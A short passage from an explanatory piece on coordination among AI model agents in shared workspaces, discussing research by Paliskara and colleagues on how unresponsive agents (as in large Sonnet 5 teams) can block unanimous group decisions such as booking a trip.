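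Such a program isn't always possible. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many shared workspaces arise without anyone designing them, so there may be nobody to install a referee or appoint a lead. If everyone must confirm, a single inactive agent can also block the plan. If only one in ten agents responded, as in the largest Sonnet 5 teams, the group would never book anything. The colleagues taking the trip would have to set a deadline and decide beforehand whether an assistant that misses it counts as agreeing to the booking or leaving the trip.
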